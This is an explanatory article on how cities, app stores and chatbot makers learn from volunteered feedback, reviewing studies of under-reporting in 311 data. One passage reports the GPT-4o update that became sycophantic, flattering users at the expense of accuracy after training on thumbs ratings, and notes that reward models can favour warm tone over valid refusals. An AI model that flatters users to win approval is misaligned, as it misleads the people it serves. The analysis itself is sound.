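# Complaint-driven learning and the overrepresentation of vocal users

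## How systems learn from complaints, and whom they miss

Complaint-driven learning is the practice of deciding what to fix or change mainly from volunteered feedback, such as complaints, ratings or praise. Cities find potholes this way, software makers find bugs, and AI companies adjust how their chatbots answer. But some people send more feedback than others who have the same experience. An operator that acts on whatever arrives can end up serving these vocal users best, even if no one chose that outcome. Survey researchers reduce this problem by asking a random sample of people the same questions, rather than relying on those who choose to write in.

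A 311 system is a North American city service that lets residents report non-emergency problems by phone, web or app. New York City's opened in 2003 and is the largest in the United States. It received 36.5 million contacts in 2025, including 17 million calls and 16.4 million online visits, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Visits NYC311 Call Center to Thank Staff* (2026). Many of these are questions, for instance about recycling rules. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, put the number of reports at over 3 million a year. At the city's parks department, which took part in their study, a report about a street tree may lead to an inspection. Whether a maintenance crew follows depends on the inspector's judgment of the risk.

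On Apple's App Store, users rate an app from one to five stars and can add a written review. Apple's developer guide *Ratings, reviews, and responses* explains that the App Store combines individual ratings into a summary rating, which appears on the app's page and in search results. Apple's *App Store search* notes that ratings and reviews can also influence an app's search ranking. The feedback reaches both customers choosing an app and the developer deciding what to repair.

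User-feedback fine-tuning further trains a deployed model on its own users' reactions, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it uses ChatGPT's thumbs ratings this way. Meta has published a more detailed account of a similar process, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), in which Han, Chen and colleagues trained a model on "Love Reactions", the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave by pressing and holding on a response. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one.

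### From a problem to a change

The three systems share a sequence of five steps:

1. A problem occurs.
2. Someone notices it.
3. That person decides to report it.
4. The operator ranks the reports.
5. The service or the model changes.

A problem can drop out at any step. Some faults never get past the second step because they are hard to see. Parks inspectors told Liu and colleagues that residents struggle to spot problems with tree roots and sewers because they are often underground. The study's estimates support this. In Manhattan, people take about 2 days on average to first report a hazardous tree, but about 111 days for a typical root, sewer or sidewalk problem. Similarly, a chatbot user who does not know that an answer is false has no reason to mark it down.

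At the fourth step, the operator applies its own rules. New York's parks department prioritizes the more hazardous types of problem, problems that several people have reported, and problems reported earlier. The last two rules are sensible, but both favor places where residents report readily.

In a city or a software company, people do most of the work of ranking complaints and making changes. User-feedback fine-tuning automates much of that work with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Developers then use its scores to train another model. Meta's researchers trained their reward model on a million examples, each containing the recent conversation, the chatbot's response and a label recording whether the user had left a heart. Hearts are so rare that the researchers raised the share of examples with one to 10%. The reward model estimates the probability that any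 response, including one no user has seen, would earn a heart. The researchers then had the chatbot write four responses to each prompt, scored them with the reward model, and trained the chatbot toward the best one. They did the same with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, each on its own set of prompts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same loop in general terms. The model writes responses, the company rates them against several reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The weight of each signal shapes the resulting model. A reward model built on user reactions affects every conversation, including those of people who have never rated a response, so the preferences of a very small group can change the answers everyone gets.

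### Why people speak or stay silent

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of the third step in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People dissatisfied with a firm, organization or state can leave, which he called exit, or stay and say what is wrong, which he called voice. An operator can tell from exit that something has gone wrong, but it needs voice to learn what. Hirschman also argued that people complain less when leaving is easy, and that loyalty makes them more willing to stay and complain.

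By this argument, many dissatisfied users of apps and chatbots will probably leave without complaining, because they only have to delete the app or close a window. Those who stay to complain are likely to be unusually attached to the product. Leaving a city is expensive, so dissatisfied residents ought to complain more. But as Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* points out, complaining is often harder and more stressful than leaving, and some people can do neither. For example, if a tenant without heat cannot afford to move and does not call 311, the city cannot distinguish that tenant from one whose radiator works.

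Several things affect whether a person who has noticed a problem will report it. Reporting takes time and effort, and language can be a barrier, which New York tries to lower by offering interpretation in more than 175 languages. People also have to know how to report. A resident has to know that the city will deal with the problem and that 311 is the way to ask, and a user of Meta's chatbot has to discover that holding a finger on a message brings up a heart. Someone whose last three reports brought no repair crew has little reason to send a fourth. Trust matters too, because a report means contact with an authority or a company. Liu and colleagues name both access and trust in government among the influences on reporting, and they consider the public's behavior hard to change for that reason.

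Strength of feeling differs from the other factors because it depends on the experience itself. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, observe that people who rate chatbot answers are mostly very satisfied or very dissatisfied. Something delighted them or, far more often, something went wrong. The large group who found the answer adequate mostly don't rate it.

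Researchers can more easily show that groups differ in how readily they report problems than explain why. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) compared heat and hot water complaints from New York buildings in similar physical condition. Neighborhoods that complained less than expected had higher unemployment, larger minority populations and more residents with limited English. Language is an obvious possible reason, but these neighborhoods may also trust the city less or have less hope of a repair, and this kind of comparison cannot separate the explanations.

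### What a count of reports measures

The effect of silence on the operator's picture comes down to a simple identity:

expected reports = incidence × reporting rate

Incidence is how often a problem occurs, whether or not anyone reports it. The reporting rate is how readily people report the problem when it does occur. Suppose a city has two districts and counts each pothole once, no matter how many people call about it.

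| | Potholes | Share that residents report | Potholes the city hears about |
|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| District B | 200 | 20% | 40 |

District A has 100 potholes and District B has 200, but residents report 60 in A and 40 in B, so the city sends its crews to A first. The city ranks the districts in the wrong order because A's residents are three times as likely to report a pothole, which more than offsets B's larger number of potholes. If A's residents were only one and a half times as likely to report one, the city would still underestimate B's need but would rank the districts correctly. Even if the crews fill every reported pothole, 40 remain in A and 160 in B, so B goes from having twice as many potholes as A to having four times as many.

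Liu and colleagues found that some neighborhoods report problems three times as quickly as others, even when the type and severity are the same.

The city cannot tell from its list of reports how many potholes it has. Forty reports could come from 200 potholes at a reporting rate of 20%, or from 50 potholes at a rate of 80%. Liu and colleagues proved that a record with only one report per incident is not enough to separate the number of incidents from the reporting rate. Doing so requires more information, such as duplicate reports from several people about the same fault. Policing data have the same problem, since a high number of arrests may mean more crime or simply more police.

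Researchers often express the reporting rate as reports per day instead of as a probability, because delay matters too. If people report a fault at a steady average rate of λ times a day, the average wait for the first report is 1/λ days, and the chance that at least one report arrives within T days is 1 − e^(−λT). At a rate of 0.1 a day, the average wait is 10 days, and a fault that lasts a month has a 95% chance of being reported. At 0.01 a day, the wait is 100 days and the chance of a report within the month falls to 26%. So in a district where people rarely report faults, the city never hears about most of them and hears late about the others.

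The pothole example is a case of selection bias, the error that arises when the cases an operator observes differ systematically from those it does not. In a harder form, which statisticians call *missing not at random*, whether the operator observes a case depends on the value it wants to know. A city that estimates the average danger of its damaged trees only from the trees in its reports will get too high a figure, because people report dangerous trees sooner. A company that averages its chatbot's ratings has the same problem if unhappy users rate more often than happy ones. Knowing which neighborhood or topic each report came from does not remove the error, because it arises within every neighborhood and topic.

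Morandi and Viswanathan estimated the size of this error in a simulation. They used chatbot answers that another AI model had already scored, so they knew that 62.5% of the answers were good. They then simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating when an answer was bad as when it was good. The average rating suggested that only 26% of the answers were good. The size of the gap depends on the response rates the researchers chose, and real users may behave differently. But every simulated user rated honestly, so the whole error came from who responded.

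### Hearing the wrong people, or rewarding the wrong thing

That simulation isolates one of two faults that discussions of user feedback often confuse. An operator can hear from an unrepresentative group, as the city does in the pothole example, or the people it hears from, however representative, can reward the wrong thing. If every user gave feedback, the first fault would disappear, but users who like answers that are bad for them would still reward those answers.

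Chatbot refusals of dangerous requests are an example of the latter. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them. Adding more users would not help, since most would react the same way. Filtering such cases out of the training data made little difference, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to limit the effect.

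The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. The update had made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI traced the change to several adjustments that together weakened its main reward signal, including a new signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company wrote that users sometimes favor more agreeable answers, which suggests that people were rewarding the wrong thing. OpenAI did not compare users who rated answers with those who did not, so nobody outside the company can say how much the difference between these groups contributed. The trial before launch provides a hint, though, because it also drew on usage patterns, which include people who never rate anything, and the results still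 looked favorable.

Reweighting, which counts feedback from underrepresented people more heavily, can help an operator whose vocal users differ from its quiet ones, but it does not correct a preference for flattery that both groups share.

Praise can cause both faults as easily as complaints can. Meta's hearts are concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave one as a friendly way of ending a chat. Someone who asked for help with a spreadsheet and got it is less likely to leave a heart, so a model that learns from hearts learns mostly from the warmer conversations. Han and colleagues warn that their reward model, used alone, would give too much weight to a positive tone. App developers can create a similar bias on purpose. Apple advises them to ask for a rating when users are most likely to feel satisfied, such as after finishing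 a level of a game, and to make support contacts easy to find so that a bad experience doesn't have to lead to a bad review. It also suggests that developers who can't answer every review start with those that have the lowest ratings or mention technical faults. An app's public score can therefore overrepresent satisfied users while its developer pays most attention to the angriest ones.

### The case for complaints

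Operators still have good reasons to rely on complaints. Complaints are cheap because residents and users find the problems. No city could afford to inspect every street and tree each day. Complaints also arrive quickly, while a random survey of residents would cost money and produce results weeks after a tree fell. During the blizzard of February 21–24, 2026, New Yorkers contacted 311 more than 800,000 times, according to the NYC Mayor's Office.

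Uneven reporting is also partly useful. Liu and colleagues found that residents report hazards far faster than minor damage, so reports arrive partly sorted by urgency. Han and colleagues make a further argument for AI companies to learn from user feedback. The usual alternative is to pay annotators who follow written guidelines, and their judgments may not match what ordinary users want.

Complaints also reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. Who sends them matters less here, because one credible report is enough to establish that a fault exists, although a fault that affects only people who rarely complain can still stay hidden. The skew toward vocal users is most harmful when an operator counts complaints to decide which problem is largest, or takes silence to mean that all is well.

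The GPT-4o update illustrates both uses. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release, and its standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company launched it because of positive signals from users who had tried it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that after the release, users complained that the model had become obsequious. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days after releasing it.

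## Who files 311 requests

A neighborhood may file few 311 requests because it has few problems or because its residents do not report them, and a count of requests cannot distinguish the two. Some researchers have therefore studied problems they assume occur in all neighborhoods. In *Bias in smart city governance* (2021), Kontokosta and Hong describe a 2014 study of requests about potholes, parking meters and traffic signals by Cavallo, Lynch and Scull, who chose these because rich and poor districts both have roads. In New York, they found fewer requests where more residents were poor, elderly, Black or Hispanic. But if poorer districts have more potholes, this method understates how many go unreported there.

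Other studies add evidence from an outside measure of need, repeated reports about the same incident, or reports from neighboring areas. They disagree about several groups of residents, and much of the disagreement comes from their methods' differing assumptions.

### Street complaints in Kansas City

Kansas City, Missouri, sends inspectors to score its streets from 0 to 100, where 100 means newly paved. Kontokosta and Hong used the scores of 29,884 street segments to work out how many street complaints each part of the city ought to have filed between 2014 and 2017. They divided the city into squares 500 meters on a side and calculated for each one:

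expected complaints = u × (100 − S)/100 × L × H

Here S is the average street score in the square, L is the length of its streets, H is its number of land parcels, and u is the citywide average number of complaints per street mile per parcel. A square counted as under-reporting if its ratio of actual to expected complaints was below 1, and as over-reporting if the ratio was above 1.

By this test, 407 squares under-reported and 583 over-reported. Median income was $35,626 in the under-reporting squares and $76,768 in the over-reporting ones. Black residents made up 55% of the population in the under-reporting squares and 11% in the others.

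Residents of the under-reporting squares were less satisfied with street maintenance, averaging 2.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.91 in the over-reporting squares. Kontokosta and Hong took these averages from 21,046 responses to the city's survey of a random sample of residents, which includes people who never call 311.

However, part of the contrast comes from the formula itself. A square with an average street score of 50 needs two-thirds more complaints to reach its expected number than an otherwise identical square with a score of 70. With the same number of complaints, the square with worse streets can be classed as under-reporting and the other as over-reporting. This helps explain why street scores were at least 20 points lower in the under-reporting squares. Vacant parcels also raise the expected number, because the formula counts all parcels, even those where nobody lives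 to file a complaint. The under-reporting squares had about 23 vacant parcels on average, against 5 in the others.

Grouping neighborhoods by income avoids the circularity of grouping them by how much they report. Kontokosta and Hong calculated where pothole repairs would have gone in 2017 if the city had allocated them in proportion to complaints, so their figures also show where the complaints came from.

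| Neighborhoods | Median income | Repairs per mile, in proportion to complaints | Average street score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | $25,738 | 1.06 | 49.8 |
| Second quarter | $42,977 | 1.57 | 48.9 |
| Third quarter | $59,492 | 1.27 | 54.3 |
| Richest quarter | $97,885 | 1.32 | 59.2 |

The poorest quarter made about 20% fewer complaints per mile than the richest, although its streets were worse. But the second-poorest quarter, whose streets were just as bad, complained the most. This fits an argument Jones and colleagues made about Detroit in 1977. They reasoned that as neighborhoods become better off, residents need city services less but know more about how to get them, so complaints should peak somewhere in the middle.

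Complaints also differed by neighborhood. Residents of the over-reporting squares complained most often about nuisances such as sidewalks, trash and trees, while residents of the under-reporting squares mainly reported threats to public safety, especially the condition of properties. Kontokosta and Hong conclude that people who live near dangerous buildings save their complaints for those buildings. That is plausible, but the researchers measured each kind of complaint as a share of the neighborhood's total. An area with many derelict buildings will have a small share of street complaints even if its residents report every pothole. The researchers had 66,308 records of code violations that could have served as an outside measure of property problems, but their formula uses only street scores.

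### Heating complaints in New York

Heat and hot water problems are the largest category of complaint to New York's 311, at about 36% of the total, but no inspector routinely checks whether apartments are warm. Housing inspectors mostly come after someone complains, so the city has no equivalent of Kansas City's street scores.

Boxer, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*, tried to infer need from the buildings, using 1.6 million complaints from October 2010 to May 2018. They distinguished two kinds of under-reporting. In non-reporting, a building has a problem at some point in the heating season and nobody calls. In less-than-expected reporting, people call, but less often than they do about buildings of similar size with problems of similar length.

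To study non-reporting, the researchers estimated two probabilities together. One is the chance that a building has a heating problem, given its age, depth, basement, boiler and other physical features. The other is the chance p that a single household calls if there is a problem, given the makeup of the neighborhood. If households decide independently, a building with n homes makes at least one call with probability

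1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each home independently has a 5% chance of calling 311, a building with four homes has a 19% chance of making at least one call, and a building with 40 homes has an 87% chance. The city will hear less from small buildings even if the people in them are just as willing to call.

The researchers could not observe which silent buildings had cold apartments, so they estimated this from building and neighborhood traits. They started with rough values for the effect of each trait and used these to calculate how likely each silent building was to have had a problem. They then re-estimated the effects using those probabilities, and repeated both steps until the estimates stabilized. For this to work, physical features have to affect only whether a problem occurs, and neighborhood traits only whether someone reports it.

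To identify buildings that reported less than expected, the researchers took those with at least one call and estimated how long the problem lasted from the dates of the calls and the date the city closed the complaints. They grouped buildings of similar size and problem duration, then ranked each building within its group by calls per home per day.

Both analyses found less reporting in neighborhoods with more residents over 70, more households with children, higher rents, and more households that speak an Asian language and limited English. Both found more reporting in neighborhoods with more Black residents. The two analyses differed on neighborhoods with more Spanish speakers with limited English. Non-reporting was less common there, but reporting less than expected was more common, probably because many of these residents live in large buildings where at least one household is likely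 to call.

The differences in under-reporting, meaning fewer reports than expected, were small. A neighborhood with a share of Black residents one standard deviation above average ranked about 1.5 percentile points higher in under-reporting, and one with a share of elderly residents that far above average ranked 0.8 points lower.

Boxer and colleagues offer other explanations for some of these patterns. They suspect that fewer calls come from high-rent buildings because managers respond quickly or tenants have other ways to get the heat fixed. They also suggest that neighborhoods with more Black residents have more frequent and perhaps more serious heating problems. Some of what the model counts as willingness to report may therefore be need that a building's age and shape do not capture.

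Estimates of unreported heating problems depend heavily on inference, as a case on Staten Island shows. A small area there has three large apartment buildings reserved for elderly people, with 265 homes in total. Residents made 12 heating calls over eight heating seasons. The buildings have physical features that usually go with heating trouble, so the model gives a high probability of unreported problems. But good maintenance would also explain so few calls, and the researchers had no temperature readings or tenant survey to check which explanation was right.

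The estimate of how long a problem lasted starts with the first call, so it omits any time before it. If the heat fails for ten days and the first tenant calls on the ninth, the record shows a problem of a day or two with a normal number of calls. The buildings slowest to report can therefore look typical.

*Equity in 311 Reporting*, an earlier study of the same kind of complaint, found the opposite pattern for rent and age, although Hong and Kontokosta worked on both studies. Neighborhoods with higher rents and more elderly residents complained more than expected. The benchmark was the probability that a building would receive a heating violation, which the researchers predicted from past violations. But inspectors mostly follow complaints, so a cold building where nobody called would rarely have received a violation, and the benchmark reproduces some of the underreporting it was supposed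 to expose.

The predictions were also high, flagging about 24% of buildings as likely to have a violation in a single season, although inspectors had issued violations to only 5% over the three previous seasons. Many of the 19,317 buildings counted as under-reporting may have had working heat. The two studies agree most clearly that neighborhoods where more people speak limited English report less.

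### What duplicate reports reveal

Liu and colleagues avoided the need for a benchmark by using the fact that several people often report the same damaged tree. Their method has three steps:

1. The first report proves that the incident exists, and the clock starts then.
2. The researchers count later reports until the city inspects the tree or orders work on it, or until 100 days have passed.
3. They divide the number of later reports by the total observation time.

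In symbols, the estimated reporting rate is

λ̂ = later reports ÷ total days of observation

Suppose a city tracks three similar trees for 10, 20 and 30 days after their first reports and receives 0, 1 and 2 further reports. That is 3 reports over a total of 60 days, or 0.05 a day for each tree. At that rate, the average wait for a report is 1/0.05, or 20 days. The city can use this to estimate how long the trees went unreported, even though it doesn't know when they broke.

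The method leaves out the first report because every incident in the records has one. Counting it would give 6 reports over 60 days in this example and double the rate. The calculation also relies on the fact that when reports arrive randomly at a steady rate, the expected wait for the next one is the same whenever the clock starts. If people report a tree at the same rate before and after the first report, the later reports can be used to estimate how long the first one took.

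The end of the observation period must also be chosen carefully. The method allows for the possibility that the city may inspect a tree sooner because it has received many reports. But ending the period at the last report would leave out the time without reports that follows. In a simulation with a true rate of 2 reports a day, Liu and colleagues estimated a rate of about 2 when they used the correct end point and almost 9 when they ended the period at the last report. Counting the incidents that people reported gave estimates from 1.2 to 6, depending on how many incidents occurred.

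For New York, they used 223,416 requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020, and ended up with 81,638 incidents to analyze. A statistical model let them estimate a rate for each combination of borough, type of problem, tree condition and inspector's risk score. The resulting average delays before the first report were:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition, highest risk score | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
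| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition, medium-high risk score | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or sidewalk problem, tree in fair condition, lower risk score | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Delays in Queens are about twice as long in every row because the model gives each borough a single multiplier for all types of problem.

Residents reported problems faster in neighborhoods that were denser, richer and whiter. A one standard deviation increase in density was associated with a reporting rate about 8% higher. The same increase was associated with a rate 5.8% higher for the share of white residents, about 5% higher for income, about 4% higher for the share of college graduates, and about 4% lower for the share of Black residents. When the researchers analyzed several traits together, including density, the link with college education disappeared, but the links with income and the share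 of white residents remained. No single trait accounts for much of the threefold gap between the fastest and slowest neighborhoods.

These rates measure how quickly problems with trees are reported, so they don't show how likely any one person is to report them. A broken branch on a busy Manhattan street may be reported quickly because thousands of people walk past it, even if each of them is no more likely to call than someone in Queens. Adjusting for population density helps, but density figures leave out the commuters and visitors who fill parts of Manhattan during the day.

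### How far to trust the tree estimates

On August 4, 2020, Tropical Storm Isaias brought down trees across New York, and the parks department received 15,266 requests in a day instead of the usual 200 or so. Because the time of the damage was roughly known, Liu and colleagues could compare their predicted reporting delays with the real ones. When they sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the average predicted and real delays matched closely, with a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents the correlation was only 0.20, so the method is informative about groups of trees but not very informative about a particular tree.

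The gap between Manhattan and Queens is less certain. Most damaged trees receive only one report, and a steady reporting rate would produce fewer single-report trees. Liu and colleagues therefore assumed that some incidents can never receive a second report, for instance because an official has marked the tree as already reported. They estimated this share at 66%. Without that assumption, the gap nearly vanishes. Their coefficients then imply that the most hazardous trees wait about 12 days for a first report in both boroughs, instead of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens.

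The researchers describe the two versions as giving similar results. This is true for types of problem, since hazards draw the fastest reports in both, but not for Manhattan and Queens. Their preferred version better fits the large number of trees with few reports, while the simpler one better fits the trees with many. When they kept the assumption but changed the data or the observation period, Manhattan's rate ranged from about 1.7 to 3.2 times that of Queens.

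New York's parks department marks duplicate requests only for trees it has inspected, and those trees account for 63% of requests. If the department tends to inspect trees with more reports, even among similar cases, the estimated rates will be too high.

Chicago marks duplicates whether or not anyone has inspected the problem. Liu and colleagues studied 949,352 Chicago requests about potholes, street lights, water leaks and similar faults, made between March 2019 and July 2022. People again reported urgent problems faster, and open fire hydrants fastest. Reporting rates were again higher in denser neighborhoods and lower in those with more Black residents. But the patterns for income and education were reversed, with richer neighborhoods and those with more college graduates reporting more slowly. Neighborhoods with more Hispanic residents reported faster.

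The researchers do not try to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the Chicago data record the type of problem but not an inspector's score of how bad it is. If potholes in poorer areas are deeper, more people will report each one, which will inflate the method's estimate of how readily residents there report problems.

Estimating reporting rates from duplicate reports does not work for problems inside a home. If a family has bed bugs, usually only that family can report them, and one call is enough. With no later reports, the formula gives a rate of zero and an infinite delay, even if the family called within an hour. People in the same household also talk to each other, so a call by one makes a call by another less likely. This violates the method's requirement that people report independently.

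A heating failure in an apartment building falls in between. Dozens of households may notice it, but they can agree that one of them will call. Boxer and colleagues' analysis is open to the same objection, because a building where one tenant calls promptly for everyone would rank as reporting less than expected.

### What the neighbors' reports reveal

Because water spreads, an area with no flood reports probably flooded too if residents reported flooding in every area around it. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024) applied this reasoning to 311 reports of street flooding after three storms in New York in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*.

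Their model divides the city into 2,221 census tracts, small areas that the Census Bureau uses for its statistics. Each tract either flooded or did not, and its chance of flooding rises with the number of neighbors that flooded:

P(flood) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(θ₀ + θ₁N)))

N is the number of flooded neighboring tracts minus the number of dry ones, θ₀ sets how common floods are, and θ₁ sets how strongly neighbors resemble each other. For Hurricane Ida in 2021, the researchers estimated θ₁ at 0.15. If θ₀ is set to zero for illustration, a tract has an 86% chance of flooding with six flooded neighbors and a 14% chance with six dry ones.

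The model then adjusts for the lack of a report from the tract itself, based on how likely its residents are to report a flood. For example, a tract with six flooded neighbors starts with an 86% chance of having flooded. If no report comes in, that chance falls to 81% where residents would report a flood 30% of the time, and to 38% where they would report one 90% of the time. The researchers estimated the floods and these reporting rates together, basing the rates on each tract's population, income, education, race, age and home ownership.

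Agostini and colleagues combined data from the three storms and estimated that the reporting rate for white residents was 24% higher than for Black residents, 18% higher than for Hispanic residents and 12% higher than for Asian residents. The rates are averages over the tracts where each group lives, not measurements of individuals.

Nobody had a full record of which streets flooded, so the researchers tested the model on later reports. They fitted it to roughly the first four hours after Ida began, when 177 tracts had reported, and predicted which others would report over the following week. The score was the probability that the model ranked a tract that later reported above one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.680, compared with 0.647 for ranking tracts by the share of neighboring tracts that had reported.

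However, a version that gave every tract the same reporting rate scored 0.682. Modeling floods and reports separately improved the predictions, but letting reporting vary between groups did not improve this score. The test could show little about whether such variation matters, because it counts a prediction of no report as correct even when a tract floods and nobody reports it. Allowing for unequal reporting raised the score from 0.520 to 0.642 in simulated data, where the researchers knew the true floods, but they had built unequal reporting into those data.

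### Do homeowners or renters report more?

Agostini and colleagues found higher flood reporting rates in tracts with more owner-occupied homes, while Liu and colleagues found that New Yorkers reported damaged trees faster in neighborhoods with more renters. Homeowners may have more reason to report a flood, since it can ruin their property, but the two methods also allow other explanations for the difference.

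The flood model gives every tract the same initial chance of flooding, apart from the influence of its neighbors. A large or low-lying tract is more likely to flood, and the model can wrongly attribute its extra reports to a greater willingness to report. The researchers found signs of this error with population density. Denser tracts appeared to report less, which is implausible because more people are there to see the water, and the effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the tracts with cells of nearly equal area. Areas of owner-occupied homes are often less dense, so the same error could inflate their estimated reporting rates. The estimated effect of homeownership had the same direction in the equal-area version but was less certain.

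The link between renting and tree reporting barely changed when Liu and colleagues adjusted for density, but it shrank by more than half when they compared neighborhoods only within the same borough. Much of the link therefore comes from differences between boroughs, such as the fast reporting in Manhattan. That finding in turn depends on the assumption about trees that never attract a second report. In Chicago, the same method found no clear link with renting on its own, and slower reporting in renter neighborhoods after adjustment for income, density and other traits. The evidence does not establish that either owners or renters are generally more ready to report.

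### Which neighborhoods report less

For income and race, the studies allow a wider comparison.

| Study | Problem | Richer areas report | Areas with more Black residents report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kontokosta and Hong | Streets, Kansas City | More | Less |
| *Equity in 311 Reporting* | Heating, New York | More | Not given separately |
| Boxer and colleagues | Heating, New York | Less | More |
| Liu and colleagues | Trees, New York | Faster | Slower |
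| Liu and colleagues | Streets and water, Chicago | Slower | Slower |
| Agostini and colleagues | Floods, New York | More | Less |

Income has no consistent effect on reporting. Areas with more Black residents reported less, or more slowly, in all four analyses of problems in public places, although the Kansas City result is partly due to the formula used. This pattern did not hold for heating complaints, but the city has no independent record of heating problems, and these neighborhoods may have worse ones.

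The link between income and reporting probably also depends on the type of problem. A tenant in an expensive building can call the manager about a cold radiator, so that tenant may lose nothing by not calling 311. A building manager can't fix a flooded street. Low reporting is a sign of neglect only where people have no other way to get the problem fixed, and none of the three methods measures whether they have another way.

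### From neighborhoods to heavy reporters

These comparisons are between places. As Boxer and colleagues point out, fewer heating calls from areas with many elderly residents would not show that elderly people call less than their neighbors. Kontokosta and Hong cite two studies with data closer to the individual level. In Boston, O'Brien matched requests to the home addresses of registered 311 users, who made up 46% of all users, and found that more than 80% of these registered users reported problems within 150 meters of home. That supports treating requests from an area as coming mostly from its residents. In San Francisco, Wu found from a survey that people used 311 more if they were comfortable with technology or often used parks, libraries and public transportation.

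Neighborhood totals also don't show how many people file requests. A hundred requests could come from a hundred residents, or from two who report every problem they see on a daily walk. The studies compared above do not count requests per person, but Liu and colleagues did address repeated calls from the same person about the same tree. Parks staff told them that residents do this even though they can check the status of a request online.

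The department gave the researchers scrambled versions of callers' names, phone numbers and email addresses, which let them remove repeat calls without identifying anyone. This method could miss repeat calls from people who left no details. As a stricter test, the researchers treated every anonymous caller after the first as the same person calling again. The results hardly changed, so repeat calls about one tree do not explain the borough differences.

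This filter cannot correct for a resident who reports many different trees. If one person reports every damaged tree in a neighborhood within a day and nobody else ever calls, the duplicate method estimates a rate of zero because no later reports arrive. In less extreme cases, the keenest person is still likely to report first, and the remaining residents are slower. The rate after the first report is then lower than the rate before it, so a neighborhood that depends on a few heavy reporters looks slower than it is. It also looks the same as a neighborhood where many people report occasionally but slowly, although only the first would stop reporting if one resident moved away.

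## How 311 reports shape city services

Unequal reporting harms residents when it changes what the city does for them. Once a request arrives, staff triage it by urgency and may then send an inspector and issue a work order for a repair. They can delay or close a request at any stage, so two neighborhoods that report problems equally quickly can still receive different service.

### From a request to a repair

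Many requests never lead to a repair. Liu and colleagues examined public records of 569,340 requests about New York's street trees from February 2015 to September 2022, and found that the parks department had inspected 64% of them. Inspectors prioritized hazards, following up on 76% of those requests with a median wait of 2.8 days, compared with 34% of pruning requests with a median wait of 18 days.

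Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling the Queue* that New York's buildings department sorts complaints mainly by severity code and order of arrival. About 60% of the 103,598 elevator complaints they collected from 2020 to 2025 closed with no action, and about 20% led to enforcement.

Slow reporting can lead to slow service when a city handles requests in the order they arrive. A tree that broke two weeks ago but was first reported today goes behind a similar tree that broke and was reported yesterday. The city applies the same rule to both requests, but the rule doesn't count the two weeks before anyone reported the first tree.

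In a February 2025 field experiment in Calgary, Canada, students looked for pairs of similar problems in the same neighborhood, such as two patches of graffiti, and flipped a coin to decide which one to report to 311. They returned three to ten days later to see which problems remained. Ahmad, Eng and colleagues (2025), in *Do 311 Service Request Systems Increase Responsiveness?*, found that reporting a problem raised the chance of a fix by 26 percentage points. Since 37% of all 250 problems were gone, this means the city or someone else had dealt with about half of the reported problems and a quarter of the others. Neighborhoods where residents don't report problems therefore miss out on repairs.

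The experiment found no difference in the effect of a report between more and less disadvantaged neighborhoods, but this result is less precise than the researchers say. Within their margin of error, the effect could differ by about 20 percentage points, in either direction, between two neighborhoods 20 points apart on the city's equity index. The neighborhoods in the experiment spanned roughly 40 points on that index. An experiment with 250 problems can show that reports work, but it would probably miss a moderate difference in how well they work for different groups.

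### Equal waits for the same request, unequal waits on average

Hamel and Holliday (2024), in *Unequal Responsiveness in City Service Delivery*, compared response times between neighborhoods using about 42 million requests made to 13 large US cities between 2011 and 2019. Whiter and richer neighborhoods got faster responses on average, but they found no evidence that cities responded faster to these neighborhoods for the same type of request.

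Both results can be true because neighborhoods request different services. Suppose a city takes 2 days to collect missed trash and 20 days to repair a sidewalk in every neighborhood, and two neighborhoods each make 100 requests.

| | Missed trash, 2 days each | Broken sidewalks, 20 days each | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighborhood A | 80 requests | 20 requests | 5.6 days |
| Neighborhood B | 50 requests | 50 requests | 11 days |

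Residents of B wait almost twice as long on average, although the city handles each type of request equally fast in both places.

Hamel and Holliday's online appendix shows that requests from the least white tenth of neighborhoods took about 18% longer than requests from the whitest tenth. Among requests of the same type, in the same city and month, the difference was less than half a percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The pattern for income is less regular. On average, the poorest tenth did not wait clearly longer than the richest tenth, but the third-poorest tenth waited about 11% longer. Among requests of the same type, several middle-income groups waited 3% to 4% longer than the richest, while the poorest did not.

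The researchers also had data on expected wait times for requests in six of the cities. These waits were 38% longer in the least white tenth of neighborhoods than in the whitest tenth, and 36% longer in the poorest tenth than in the richest. But for the same type of request, waits were nearly identical across neighborhoods. This supports the explanation that non-white and poor neighborhoods tend to request jobs that take longer.

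But a city could also be slow at certain jobs because the people who request them have little influence. Hamel and Holliday tested for this by checking whether a service slowed after the share of demand from non-white or poor neighborhoods grew, and found no sign that it did. Their test can detect a city that reacts to changing demand, but it would be less likely to detect one that had underfunded sidewalk repair since long before 2011.

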